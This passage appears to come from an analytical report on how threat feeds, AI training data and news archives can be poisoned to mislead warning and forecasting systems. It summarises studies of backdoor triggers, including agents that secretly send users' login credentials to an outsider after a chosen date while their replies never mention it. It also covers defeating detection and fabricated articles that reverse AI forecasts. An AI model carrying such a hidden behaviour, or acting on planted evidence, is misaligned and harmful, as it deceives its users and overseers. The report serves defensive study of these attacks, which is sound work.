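The simplest defence is to read only trusted sources, but that delays warnings. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, cite research that found tweets relevant to a flaw up to 148 days before the official US vulnerability database listed it. They also note that organisations rarely disclose deliberate poisoning of their threat feeds, so outsiders can't tell how common it is. In related cases, criminals advertise "fresh" stolen data that is invented or years old, and news sites and threat feeds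 repeat the claim before anyone checks it. In an earlier case, someone uploaded altered variants of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a shared service for examining suspicious files, and detection systems that relied on the service classified the variants as the ransomware itself.

Khurana and colleagues tried to filter out bad sources automatically. They collected 14,500 posts from security forums on Reddit and had graduate students judge the credibility of a sample. Their software scored posts by their wording, length and age, the author's standing on the site, and the reputation of any linked website. It was right 71.5% of the time on a test with equal numbers of credible and non-credible posts. It accepted 26% of the posts that were not credible and rejected 31% of those that were.

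About 79% of the posts in the labelled sample were credible. With that mix, the filter would raise the credible share of the posts it lets through to about 91%, but it would also discard nearly a third of the credible posts, which is a serious drawback for a warning system. The software also treated older posts as more credible, which is a problem when the purpose is to hear about threats early. A patient attacker can also build up an account's standing before using it.

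Three years later, researchers showed that experts could not reliably recognise machine-written reports either. Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on security news, vulnerability records and technical reports. They showed real and generated texts to ten professionals with an average of 15 years' experience. The professionals accepted 220 of 280 fakes as true, and only 206 of 280 real reports, so they did no better than guessing. They were not allowed to look anything up, which made the test harder than ordinary work. Ranade and colleagues then took a database that security software could query and added a fake report about a real intrusion. The answers to queries mixed the invented details with true ones.

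Shafee and colleagues tested the idea again with newer models and far more text. They generated 11,074 messages that used the vocabulary of security warnings but described no threat, and removed 1,340 that human experts found unconvincing. A specialised classifier accepted 97% of the remaining messages as security-related, GPT-4o accepted 75% and the newer GPT-5-mini accepted 68%. The models had to decide only whether each message was about security, not whether it was true, so these results are less alarming than they seem. They are still a concern because some systems do little other checking before they show a public post to an analyst.

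The damage can also build up over time, because some systems learn from the alerts that analysts confirm. Shafee and colleagues added 9,402 of the accepted fakes to the specialised classifier's training data over seven rounds. Performance held up until the total reached about 4,500. By the end, the classifier missed 5,537 genuine security messages, up from 734. An attacker would have to keep getting fakes past the analysts for a long time, so this attack takes much more effort than a single false report.

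### What has replaced the 2018 score

Newer scoring methods look at how documents support one another. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, adapt PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports seldom link to each other, so a language model compares pairs of documents and adds a link wherever a later one appears to continue the claims of an earlier one. In a collection of *n* documents, the basic score of document *d* is

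*α*(*d*) = 0.15/*n* + 0.85 × Σ *s*(*e*, *d*) *α*(*e*)

The sum runs over the later documents *e* that build on *d*, and *s*(*e*, *d*) is the share of *e*'s total link weight that goes to *d*. The method then lowers the scores of old documents and adds credit for the author's previous work. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves twice as many relevant passages as it needs and keeps the higher-scoring half.

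Jia and colleagues tested the method on five questions about hacking groups, with ten planted passages for each. The model answered four correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which the search found only planted passages. In another test, a fake blog post described an internet address as safe, and the attacker planned to use that address later. Without the scores, the model labeled the address harmless. With them, its answer was "unknown", which is right provided that the software does not treat "unknown" as "harmless".

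The test used only five questions and about 300 excerpts, so it is only a demonstration. The formula also gives every new document the minimum score, 0.15/*n*, because links run only from later documents to earlier ones. The first honest report of a new attack therefore starts with the same score as a fabrication, which is a serious weakness for a warning system. An author's good record helps, but new authors don't have one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the problem but did not measure how many honest reports the method would suppress.

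They also assumed the attacker does not know about the scoring. An attacker who does could publish follow-up articles to raise a false report's score. If 20 articles build on that report and nothing else, its basic score rises to 1 + 0.85 × 20 = 18 times the minimum. This effect may be faintly visible in the results, where the passages planted in groups of ten had top scores between 0.22 and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the lone blog post scored 0.05.

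*Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) tested AI agents that analyse software flaws using a library of 8,651 write-ups. A single false write-up, which took 30 to 60 minutes to produce, could mislead an agent. When no correct account was available, Claude accepted the false claim in all five of its challenges, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each accepted it in all nine of theirs. In four of those nine challenges, the false claim led agents to dismiss a real flaw.

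The agents did better when they could find contrary evidence. In one full run, an agent retrieved the false write-up but rejected it after reading program code that contradicted it. In another, the agent accepted a false claim about an outside component that it could not inspect. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that had fooled the older Opus 4, though others fooled both. These were puzzles about exploiting flaws, so the success rates do not apply to alert triage, but an analyst's assistant faces the same difficulty with any claim it cannot check.

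Park and colleagues found that telling agents to verify claims and giving them several sources both helped, but less so when evidence was scarce, as it is for newly discovered flaws. An assistant reading about such a flaw might check its own organisation's logs for confirmation, but the same attacker may have written some of the text in them. The safest fields to check are those the defender's equipment fills in, such as the time of a connection or the amount of data that left the network. Even these are reliable only while the intruder does not control the machine that records them.

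## Hidden triggers planted in training data

The false logs and reports described so far mislead a model that works as its developers intended. An attacker who can corrupt the training data can instead plant a hidden trigger, also called a backdoor. A backdoor suits a surprise attack because the model behaves normally until the chosen phrase or pattern appears.

### How a model learns to overlook something

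Suppose an agency trains an image model to find missile launchers in satellite photographs, using 20,000 labelled pictures. For each picture, the training software compares the model's answer with the label and adjusts the model's weights slightly to bring its answer closer to the label. An attacker has slipped in 100 pictures of launchers that have an odd pattern painted on the roof and are labelled "lorry". If the model ignores the pattern, it identifies these as launchers, and the software counts all 100 answers as wrong. To match the false labels and still recognise ordinary launchers, the model has to learn to let the pattern override everything else in the picture.

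The agency then tests the model on pictures it held back. If those came from a clean source, none shows the paint, and the model scores as well as an uncorrupted one. If the agency held back a random tenth of the same collection, about ten painted launchers end up in the test with their false labels, so the test counts "lorry" as the right answer for them.

Similarly, a language model that sorts intercepted messages might learn to rate any message containing a certain code word as routine.

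Attackers usually have trouble getting a trigger in front of the finished model. With a warning system this is easier, because the system watches the adversary's own vehicles and messages, and the adversary decides what to paint on them or write in them. (Paint still has to show up at the satellite's resolution, from different angles and through dust or snow.)

Both cases are hypothetical. The Idaho students planted working triggers in small models that classify reactor data, but the larger experiments below all used language models.

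### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If attackers needed to control a fixed percentage, large models would be safer than small ones, because developers train large models on more text and the attacker would have to plant more.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents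 at random points in the data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was gibberish. After a trigger phrase, the model was supposed to produce random text, and otherwise to write normally. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the text before it. For a passage of *N* tokens,

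perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token | preceding text))

A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely ones. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

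Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 7,000 documents of the same length for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest. As training sets grow, an attacker therefore needs about the same number of documents but has more places to plant them.

Anthropic's own account of the study gives a reason not to overrate this result. Anthropic says attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any chosen page into a training set, and someone who could guarantee one page could simply make it longer. But getting a page in may not be very difficult. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

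A second set of experiments is closer to how an agency would probably build a warning model, by taking an existing model and training it further on a smaller collection of its own (fine-tuning). Here the trigger made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The researchers fitted a formula to the success rate, where *n* is the total number of examples and *β* the number of poisoned ones:

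success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

With 50 poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate of 85–86% whether the collection holds 1,000 examples or 100,000. With 20, the rate falls from 61% to 49% over the same range. Other formulas could fit the data about as well, but adding clean data is still a weak defence once an attacker has planted a few dozen examples.

### Harder behaviour and later training

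Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and it would alert any analyst who saw it. To cause a missed warning, an attacker needs a model that otherwise works but gets one kind of case wrong. Souly's team also tested a slightly more selective behaviour, a switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. Switching languages is still much simpler than following a complex policy, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the 250-document result does not prove that such a policy could be planted in a leading model.

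The gibberish experiment also stopped before the stage when developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In a smaller test, Souly and colleagues gave models with the language-switching trigger extra training on German questions with English answers. This nearly eliminated the switch in one model, and 100 such examples cut the trigger's success rate below 30% in another. The result is encouraging, but the researchers knew which behaviour to correct. An agency unaware of the painted launchers would not know which examples to train on.

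A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was planted text, and then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. All three later training stages used clean data. The trigger was meant to make the agent run one fixed harmful command. The table shows the share of test requests on which the agent ran that command at least once in 32 tries.

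| Parameters | Trigger is ordinary text | Trigger is a rare string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A hidden trigger for a harmful action can survive clean later training, and among these models it survived better in the larger ones. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability and almost never ran the command without the trigger. The ordinary-text trigger is especially troubling because the victim's own requests would contain that kind of text, and it worked on examples that the models had never seen in training. In a warning system, such a trigger might be the name of a border town.

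But these results needed about 500,000 planted documents. In a single run with the largest model and the rare string, Hu's team cut the number to 2,500, and the success rate fell to 1.4%. Triggering gibberish took only 250 documents, far fewer than the half a million needed for a moderately reliable action, although the two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

Counting one success in 32 tries also overstates how well the attack would work against a warning system. An agent that ran the command on only 8% of tries would run it at least once in 32 tries about 93% of the time. That is enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but an army using a trigger that worked 8% of the time to hide 200 vehicles would hide only about 16.

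A trigger is much more reliable when the attacker controls the fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as a publisher releasing a corrupted model for others to download. Their agents worked normally until the computer's date reached a chosen year. After that, the agents still did the task the user had asked for, but they also sent the user's login credentials to an outsider. They did this on at least 99.6% of requests, and in the main test their replies never mentioned it.

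In 161 training runs, models never learned the trigger from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. They often learned it from about 1,000 or more. Near that threshold, chance had a large effect. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with almost the same training error, but the trigger's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

These results suggest that a warning agency should worry more about who published the model it started from and who supplied its fine-tuning data than about 250 web pages. But the largest commercial models are far bigger than any in these experiments, and they will be easier to corrupt if the trend in the table continues.

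### Waiting for a crisis

The date trigger in *SilentCall* is a simple case of dormant poisoning. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, uses this term for corruption that stays inactive until a crisis, a specific trigger or a particular operational setting activates it. A state can plant it long before it is needed, leaving the defender unsure whether any given model is clean.

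A tester can expose a simple date trigger by setting the clock forward. A trigger tied to the crisis would be harder to find. Pallakonda and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which the trigger was news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Agencies have little choice but to test their warning models on past crises, and those tests would never set off such a trigger. Invented headlines about future events might, and they would be easy to add to the tests.

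Waiting is risky for the attacker too. The agency may replace the model, or weaken the trigger by training the model further. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. The attacker usually can't check whether the trigger still works, because testing it on the live system might reveal it. A general who relies on a trigger planted four years earlier when sending a column towards a border takes a considerable risk, so dormant poisoning is probably more useful as an addition to camouflage than as a replacement for it.

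### Why detection is difficult

Filtering the training data is the obvious defence, but Hershkovitz warns that screening tools struggle to detect planted samples that look valid. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly every planted document, because so few are enough to create a trigger.

That seems too pessimistic for the simplest attacks. Since 100 documents were too few in the gibberish experiment, a filter that caught two thirds of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack. An attacker could respond by planting more documents. Getting 250 past a filter that catches 99% would take about 25,000. A state with a language model could write that many quickly, but publishing them without leaving an obvious pattern is harder. Filters also remove some clean documents by mistake, though a web-scale developer can lose one in a thousand with little effect. Such mistakes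 matter more to a warning agency that has 300 pictures of a rare launcher, because the odd-looking ones may show genuine variants that the model should be trained on.

Searching the data for the trigger itself may not work either. Researchers cited by Souly and colleagues taught a model to respond to prompts that never appeared in its training data.

The alternative is to test the finished model, but a tester is very unlikely to guess the trigger. If the trigger is two words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 100 million ordered pairs, and trying a million of them gives a 1% chance of finding it. Near misses help little, because the models in the 250-document study mostly did not respond to phrases that resembled the trigger. Ordinary benchmarks also failed in *SilentCall*, where 18 of them did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones given the same fine-tuning.

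Three other methods did work on *SilentCall*:

- A monitor that examined each action before it ran caught every instance of the credential theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. It faced only one kind of theft, so this says little about how it would handle others.
- Raising the randomness of the model's output made the planted action leak out occasionally without the trigger. One model leaked on about 1.3% of ordinary requests, and at that rate 300 requests would expose it 98% of the time.
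- An auditor could compare the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe. This is practical for a large model library, but not for most users.

The first two methods rely on catching something the model does, such as an agent sending out passwords. This is a problem for warning systems, because a model that mistakes a launcher for a lorry only gives it a low score, as it does thousands of real lorries.

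The agency can have people recheck a random sample of the objects the model dismissed, but launchers may be so rare among them that the sample misses them all. Suppose 40 painted launchers are among 100,000 dismissed objects. If analysts recheck 1% of the objects, they have only about a one in three chance of seeing at least one launcher. A second model from a different developer, trained on different data, would do better because it should not have learned to respond to the paint.

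Hershkovitz points out that human experts may not be independent of the model, because analysts and AI systems both learn from Wikipedia, scientific papers and other shared sources, and can rely on the same corrupted information. Hershkovitz therefore advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will succeed, keep provenance records for their data, and practise working with AI output that is plausible but unreliable. Provenance records would not reveal a hidden trigger, but once a bad source was discovered, agencies could use them to identify the models trained on it. Removing the effect from a trained model is still expensive and unreliable, so retraining without the source is often the safest remedy.

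### Should states do this to each other?

Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should covertly corrupt the data that rivals such as China and Russia use to train military AI. One of his examples is a drone that learns to misidentify American vehicles. The article was published by the Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at the West Point military academy.

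Part of Conti's case is that corrupting data takes far fewer resources than finding and repairing the damage. The corruption can also begin in peacetime under the US law on covert action, which requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress. Even if a rival suspects its models are corrupt, it may lose confidence in them and fall back on slower human judgement.

Conti admits that it is uncertain how well corrupting training data would work. He withdraws the claim that it would "ensure misidentification" and says instead that it would make misidentification statistically more likely. He also expects rivals to check their data and monitor their models, and says the United States is itself particularly exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign datasets.

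The harm could also spread to civilians. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* contrasts corrupted data with poisoned fuel for an armoured vehicle, which has limited effects on civilians. Civilian and military users share and reuse the same datasets, so data corrupted to mislead a targeting system could end up in infrastructure or humanitarian work. Even within the targeting system, a model that mistakes tanks for lorries may also make the opposite error.

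Conti's answer is to design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. Hu's study gives this some support, since its poisoned agents almost never misbehaved without the trigger. But *SilentCall* found that triggers usually stayed that narrow only when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. Of 36 successful runs that met this condition, 31 produced a model that misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An outside attacker doesn't control how much clean data the victim uses.

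The proposal looks weakest on escalation, at least for warning systems. Conti presents poisoning as a way to prepare for war "without direct confrontation or overt escalation", and treats the rival's loss of trust in its AI as a benefit. That makes some sense for a targeting system, where hesitation means fewer strikes. But a state that can't trust an all-clear from its warning system may assume the worst and put its forces on alert. If it discovers a trigger that hides American launchers, it has good reason to think an attack is coming, because such a trigger is meant to hide one. Yet the United States may have planted it years earlier as a precaution and have no plans to attack.

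Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, describe AI tools that the US, Russian, Chinese and Israeli militaries were already using by November 2026, including Maven for targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. They see data corruption as a possible military strategy that could profoundly affect civilian uses of data. In one of their examples, Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. Anyone who corrupted those models to protect the bases would also corrupt a product that civilians use. A state that plants false documents on the public web to mislead a rival's next model may well mislead its own, since developers in both countries collect much of the same web data.

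## Fabricated news and AI forecasts of world events

A false document can also mislead a model that retrieves it, even if the model never trained on it. AI systems that forecast world events usually search the news for every question, because a language model has no information about events after its training ended. An adversary can therefore influence a forecast just by publishing an article.

### From a question to a probability

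Suppose an agency asks a forecasting system whether a neighbouring army will cross the border by 31 March. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, use a common design that answers in five steps:

1. A language model turns the question into search queries, perhaps one about troop movements and another about peace talks.
2. Search software compares the queries with a news archive and returns the 20 closest articles.
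3. The model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, and the system keeps the best.
4. The model summarises each remaining article in bullet points.
5. The model lists reasons for and against, then gives a probability. The system repeats this last step five times and takes the median.

Steps 2 and 3 select articles that resemble the question and help to answer it, but no step checks whether they are true. This favours an attacker, who can write about exactly this question, while most genuine reporters were writing about something slightly different. In Lu and Zhang's experiments, the model gave planted articles an average relevance score of 5.8, compared with 3.4 for genuine ones.

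The strongest systems search much more thoroughly. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several AI agents research the same question separately. Each agent chooses its next query based on what it has already read. A supervising language model then looks for disagreements between the agents and runs more searches to settle them. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes a simpler system, the entry from Elon Musk's company xAI on the ForecastBench leaderboard, which lets the model Grok 4.20 search the web and the social network X and averages eight of its forecasts.

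Developers accept this dependence on the news because it improves the forecasts. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Alur and colleagues found that searching the news cut their AI system's average Brier score, a measure of forecasting error where lower is better, from 0.116 to 0.085. They tested it on ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

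A single report can also be a good reason to change a forecast. When Musk announced in June 2025 that xAI would release its Grok 4 model just after 4 July, the market odds of a release that year jumped to 95–99%, and the model did come out. A system that never updated its forecasts on a single report would miss news like this.

### What one to ten false articles can do

In September 2026, Lu and Zhang tested the attack on 500 ForecastBench questions with known answers, using an archive of 17.4 million news articles. The system could retrieve only articles that a web crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date, so later news could not reveal the answer. They built three forecasters on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A model of the same size wrote false articles of 350–500 words that supported a chosen answer. The simulated attacker never saw the search queries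 and did not tune the articles to the search software.

The main results are for one forecaster, with the attacker arguing for "yes", and count only forecasts that started below 50%. One false article flipped 56% of these forecasts to above 50%. Three articles flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%, so the first article had more effect than the next nine combined.

Some of those forecasts would have flipped anyway, because the model's answers vary from run to run. Simply repeating the forecasts flipped about 12%. An article on the topic can also move a forecast regardless of what it claims, so Lu and Zhang tested five neutral articles per question, which gave equal weight to both answers. These flipped 30% of eligible forecasts to "yes". Five false articles flipped 74%, so their slant accounts for about 44 percentage points. Lu and Zhang did not test a single neutral article. A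 single false article flipped 56%, and its slant would account for 26 points of that if one neutral article had as much effect as five, or about 44 if one had no effect beyond the usual variation.

One of the questions was whether the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025. The forecaster first answered 15%. After five false articles about missing reserves and regulators' findings, it answered 95%. Tether stayed solvent, so the Brier scores were:

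- before the attack: (0.15 − 0)² = 0.0225
- after the attack: (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025

When five false articles argued against its first forecast, the best AI forecaster's average error score across all 500 questions rose from 0.184 to 0.372. That is much worse than answering 50% every time.

When all the false articles argued for "no", one forecaster's average score improved from 0.250 to 0.217, because 85% of the questions resolved to "no". The attacks a warning system is meant to predict are much rarer than the "yes" outcomes in this test, so an adversary who keeps planting reassuring stories could make the system look more accurate for years, until an attack happens.

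The three forecasters were poor to begin with. Always answering 15% would have scored 0.127 on the same questions, better than any of them. Lu and Zhang report results with and without the news for two of the forecasters, and both did better without it, partly because the average forecast rose with the number of articles retrieved, regardless of what the articles contained. This makes a false "yes" easier to produce than with a good forecaster.

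However, a model trained specifically for forecasting has the same weakness. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) put one misleading article among the evidence for each of 489 questions. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions. On about 15%, it mentioned the article but did not adopt the false evidence. An analyst who reads the model's reasoning can use these citations to find the article to check.

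Making a forecaster more cautious did not protect it from false articles. Lu and Zhang told one version to weight base rates heavily, be sceptical of single-source reports and change its forecast substantially only for concrete, confirmed developments. This version also kept fewer articles and applied a stricter relevance test. It forecast better than the ordinary version without an attack, but five false articles flipped 77% of its eligible forecasts, slightly more than the ordinary version's 74%. The stricter test removed a larger share of genuine articles than of planted ones, so on average 3.7 of the 5 articles it read were planted, compared with 4.1 of 10 for the ordinary version. The attacker could also get around the instruction to wait for confirmed developments by inventing them.

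### Why publisher labels made no difference

Lu and Zhang found that the named source of a false article made little difference to its effect on AI forecasts, although a human reader would probably trust Reuters more than an unknown website. They labelled the same false articles as coming from major news agencies, obscure sites or the outlets that appear most often in the archive. The forecasts shifted towards the attacker's answer by an average of 21.5, 21.2 and 21.4 percentage points respectively.

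Lu and Zhang conclude that the model's reasoning never takes the publisher into account. This may be partly because the system's instructions for summarising an article require specific facts and data but not their source, so the publisher's name may be lost before the model makes its forecast.

A system that shows the source beside each passage might behave differently, though not necessarily better. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade shares, found that the agents respond to surface signs of credibility rather than to verifiable evidence. An attacker can mislead a model that trusts source labels by copying the label of a reputable outlet, while a model that ignores labels will give a false story on an obscure website as much weight as a Reuters report.

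The agents also leave people less time to step in. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and share prices briefly plunged. According to *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a supervised trading desk had three minutes to flag the message, while an AI agent can take a position almost at once.

### Being found and being believed

A false article has to get through two stages. The system's search has to find it, and the model then has to follow it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, published in November, measured the two separately and used much newer models. (Stadie also worked on the AIA Forecaster, one of the systems they attacked.)

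The researchers used 183 questions about share prices and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic data. For each question, an AI model wrote one news report about an invented event that favoured the attacker's side. The reports on shares contained no prices or forecasts, so the forecaster had to work out the consequences itself. The other reports could quote invented sources but could not state the outcome. A web search was used to check that the stock-market events had not happened, and a person reviewed the articles.

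In the first test, Zhang and Stadie placed the false article at the top of five passages and gave them all to the model. They measured the reversal rate, the share of forecasts opposed to the attacker's aim that move to the attacker's side:

reversal rate = P(new forecast on the attacker's side | old forecast on the other side)

The reversal rate was 82% on the stock questions and 74% on the prediction-market questions. On stocks, it ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97% for Grok 4.20. On prediction-market questions, all four models tested were between 73% and 77%. Without the false article, repeating a stock forecast reversed 17% of those opposed to the attacker, since many were close to zero, and only 5% of prediction-market forecasts reversed.

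As a control, Zhang and Stadie used the same top position for a genuine article that the system had not retrieved. Genuine articles were not written to push the decision toward an attacker's goal, so the researchers counted any change in the decision. On stocks, genuine articles changed 22% of decisions and false ones changed 64%. On prediction-market questions, genuine articles changed 17% and false ones changed 52%. Adding a new document therefore explains about a third of the changes seen with false articles.

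The false articles were written to answer the question, while the genuine ones just happened to be available, so this control does not show that false articles sway a model more than equally relevant true ones. A true report of a huge fine would presumably have moved the forecast just as far. Zhang and Stadie also discarded false stock articles that failed to move a separate AI model in the intended direction, which probably raised the rates, but a real attacker could test articles in the same way.

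The models followed the articles partly because they had no way to check them. A real event that happened after training is as unfamiliar to a model as an invented one. In a separate test, Zhang and Stadie showed four models one passage at a time and asked whether it was fabricated. The models labeled 98% of the false articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine ones, so a filter based on these answers would discard a lot of real news.

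In the second test, the researchers added the article to the archive and let each system search for itself. Working from published descriptions, they rebuilt the AIA Forecaster with ten agents and xAI's Grok system with eight runs. For comparison, they also tested a simple system that searched once and read five passages. The table shows the results for stocks and politics.

| System | Questions | Reversal rate, article placed in context | Runs in which the system's own search found the article | Reversal rate, own search |
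| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single search | Stocks | 80% | 17% | 33% |
| AIA Forecaster | Stocks | 54% | 88% | 33% |
| Grok system | Stocks | 93% | 90% | 41% |
| Single search | Politics | 88% | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster | Politics | 63% | 98% | 63% |
| Grok system | Politics | 77% | 97% | 74% |

The systems that research most thoroughly were the most likely to find the false article. If one search has a 17% chance of finding it, ten independent searches have an 84% chance of finding it at least once. The AIA agents can each run up to six searches, though these overlap. In one run, the Grok system forecast that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% over five days. After Zhang and Stadie added a report of an invented $2.5 billion fine to the archive, the system's own search found the report, and the average forecast changed to a fall of 2.4%.

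A run counts as finding the article even if only one of the ten agents does. The other nine then dilute its effect. The agent's other reading dilutes it too, because the article is one of about 22 passages an agent sees rather than one of five. This is why the AIA Forecaster had a lower reversal rate than the single search when both had to read the article. That protection depends heavily on the underlying model. When it ran on Grok 4.20, the AIA Forecaster reversed 96% of opposing stock forecasts, almost the same as a single call to Grok.

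The political results matter most for strategic warning. The AIA Forecaster and the Grok system, which ran their own searches, reversed 63% and 74% of opposing political forecasts, about twice the rate of the single search. The gap looks smaller on stocks only because many of the single search's reversals were unrelated to the article. Even when its search missed the article, 20% of opposing stock forecasts reversed.

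Sports forecasts were the hardest to change. The AIA Forecaster reversed 22% of them when it ran its own searches, although it found the fabricated article in 88% of runs. Zhang and Stadie do not explain the difference. A plausible reason is that teams have long records of past results, which remain relevant after a single story about an injury. Wars and coups are too rare to provide such records, so a forecaster has less evidence to weigh against a fabricated report.

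### More articles and more varied articles

An attacker might publish the same story many times to make it more likely to be found. Zhang and Stadie tested this with the single search. Publishing eight versions of an article, the original and seven paraphrases, raised the chance that at least one was found from 21% to 28% and barely changed the reversal rate. The copies mostly competed with one another for the same query.

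The search found fabricated articles more often when they covered the same event from different angles. Zhang and Stadie wrote four reports of one invented event, one each about the company's earnings, its competitors, its share price and the wider economy. The search found at least one of them in 59% of runs, compared with 25% for a single article and 25% for four articles with the same angle. The varied reports covered more of the ways a system might approach the question. They shared no more words with the question than the original article did, so keyword matching does not explain the gain. The reversal rate rose from 26% to 42%, but with only 44 questions that increase could be due to chance.

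This seems to conflict with Lu and Zhang's finding that ten articles flipped far more forecasts than one. But their articles used eight editorial angles, such as a breaking report, an expert round table and a regional reaction, so adding articles usually added variety too. Their system also retrieved 20 articles at a time instead of five, which left more room for planted ones.

An adversary fabricating a border crisis might cover it from four angles, with a military report, a diplomatic report, a story about local businesses and another about cancelled trains. An analyst could easily mistake these for independent confirmation, and a system with many agents would probably find several of them.

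### A supervisor that noticed but rarely acted

The AIA Forecaster's supervisor is well placed to catch a planted story. Zhang and Stadie used an AI judge to read the explanation for every attacked stock forecast. Only 4–6% of the explanations from the agents and single runs questioned whether the invented event was real, while the supervisor noted in 29% of attacked runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage.

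The supervisor almost never changed the forecast, because it can replace the agents' average only when its confidence is high. That happened in 10 of 300 runs when Zhang and Stadie forced the fabricated article into the system's search results. Doubt about the evidence probably makes high confidence less likely, so the rule tends to keep the misled agents' average when the supervisor has spotted a problem.

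When the system did its own searches, the supervisor overrode the agents in 15 of 180 runs. In 11 of those, it moved towards the false article, which the supervisor's searches had returned every time. Checking a claim in an archive that contains the fabrication can easily produce false support for it. The supervisor is also meant to settle disagreements, and the agents may not disagree if most of them have read the same false report.

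Alur and colleagues had a good reason to restrict the supervisor. In their tests, a model that read all the forecasts and chose a final answer did worse than a plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. Letting the supervisor act on every doubt could make ordinary forecasts worse. A narrower rule, such as reducing the weight of an event that only one source reports, might avoid this, but Zhang and Stadie, who suggest it, did not test it.

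### Two contradictory articles

An adversary may succeed just by making the system so uncertain that its users ignore it, without causing a particular forecast. Planting two contradictory stories seems an obvious way to do that, and Zhang and Stadie expected it to work.

The test used 41 stock questions. Without false articles, 68% of the single-search forecasts were too small for a user to act on. One false article cut that share to 30%. Adding a second false article that argued the opposite left the share at 31%, although a sensible forecaster would have become more cautious. With both articles, the typical forecast was 1.9 times as large as before the attack, and forecasts moved in the first article's direction only 44% of the time, compared with 86% when that article appeared alone.

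In one example, the system forecast a rise of 0.6% for the chip maker Texas Instruments. Zhang and Stadie then added an invented supply deal with Apple and an invented government lawsuit. The system forecast a rise of 4.0% when the deal was listed first and a fall of 6.5% when the lawsuit was first. Order usually mattered less, and on average the top position made a difference of only about 9 percentage points.

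The models' explanations mentioned the contradiction in 83% of cases, but none of the 614 explanations expressed uncertainty about the direction. The instructions required a number every time, so the models could not decline to answer. But they were allowed to give a forecast close to zero, which would have been reasonable given two large, opposite and unconfirmed claims.

The AIA Forecaster did a little better because its agents picked different sides, so their forecasts partly cancelled out. Even so, only 61% of its forecasts were too small to act on, compared with 76% without the false articles.

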